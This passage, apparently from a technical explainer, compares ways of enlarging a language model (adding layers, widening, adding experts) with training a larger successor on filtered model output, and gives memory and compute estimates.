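| Original | 8.0 billion | 16 GB | 128 GB | 1 |
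| Twice as many feed-forward neurons | 13.7 billion | 27 GB | 219 GB | 1.7 |
| Twice as many layers | 15.0 billion | 30 GB | 240 GB | 1.9 |
| Eight experts, one used per token | 47.5 billion | 95 GB | 760 GB | 1 |

Extra layers also double the key-value cache, so the GPU can generate fewer texts at once. The network with experts needs no more arithmetic per token than the original, but its parameters no longer fit on one 80-gigabyte H100. When a GPU generates many texts together, their tokens use different experts, so the GPU still has to read most of the parameters.

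Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. *UpLoop* and *From Growing to Looping* (2026) copy these averages along with the layers, so that training continues with suitable step sizes. When a neuron is copied, halving its output weights also halves the gradients of its input weights, so developers should divide the first average for the input weights by two and the second by four.

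Growing a network saves compute because the network is smaller early in training. If it trains on half its tokens at half its final size, the run takes 75% of the compute of training at full size throughout. *From Growing to Looping* adds four layers at a time, which takes about 72% of the full-size compute for a 24-layer network if each stage's length is proportional to its depth. These savings are real only if the grown network ends up as good as one trained at full size. *Growing Transformers* (2025) lists several earlier studies in which growing a network's depth took less compute than training the final network from scratch. Adding experts saves compute because each copy inherits its pretraining, but the amount saved depends on how much further training the copies need.

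The evidence is mixed on whether adding layers or widening works better. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) cites a comparison in which adding layers made training more efficient and gave better results than widening. But in mixture-of-experts networks, *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) found that widening caused a smaller immediate loss of accuracy than adding layers. Most studies enlarge a network during pretraining, with a large corpus left to train on. Far fewer enlarge a finished model and continue training it on little data, as in a self-training run.

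A larger network doesn't automatically forget less, since the update rule is the same and forgetting can occur well below capacity. Developers can protect what the old parameters store by freezing them and training only the new ones, but the new ones can still change the answers to old questions.

### Training a larger successor

The alternative is to train a new, larger network on the old model's filtered output, together with human text. Developers can then choose any size and design, and can mix old and new material from the start instead of training on one after the other. A new network does not inherit its predecessor's loss of plasticity, and if the two models don't share starting parameters, there is less reason to expect hidden traits to pass between them.

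Pretraining a new model takes the most compute. By the usual formula, training a new 15-billion-parameter network on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling the layers of an existing 8-billion-parameter model and training it on another trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, one fifteenth as much. If a quarter of the old model's samples pass the filter, generating all the samples takes about 70% as much compute as training the successor on the accepted ones.

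A weaker generator can help a larger student if the useful information comes from another source, such as human documents that the generator rewrites. In Niklaus and colleagues' 2026 rewriting experiments, a generator much smaller than the student was usually good enough. But the students also trained on human text, and the experiments did not use the student's own predecessor as the generator.

On problems with checkable answers, a smaller generator is worthwhile if it produces more correct solutions for the same compute. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 tests, the untrained Qwen3-4B solved about half as many competition problems on the first attempt as the untrained Qwen3-8B. If its solutions are equally long, the smaller model can make about twice as many attempts for the same compute, so both would produce about the same number of correct ones. On easier problems, the smaller model's success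 rate is often more than half of the larger one's, so it needs less compute per correct solution. The successor has to generate its own attempts at problems the smaller model almost never solves.

Zweiger and colleagues propose training a dedicated SEAL model to write pretraining text for future models, but they have not tested this. Their reward would be hard to apply because testing a pretraining corpus means training a new network on it, while testing one self-edit takes less than a minute because the update is small.
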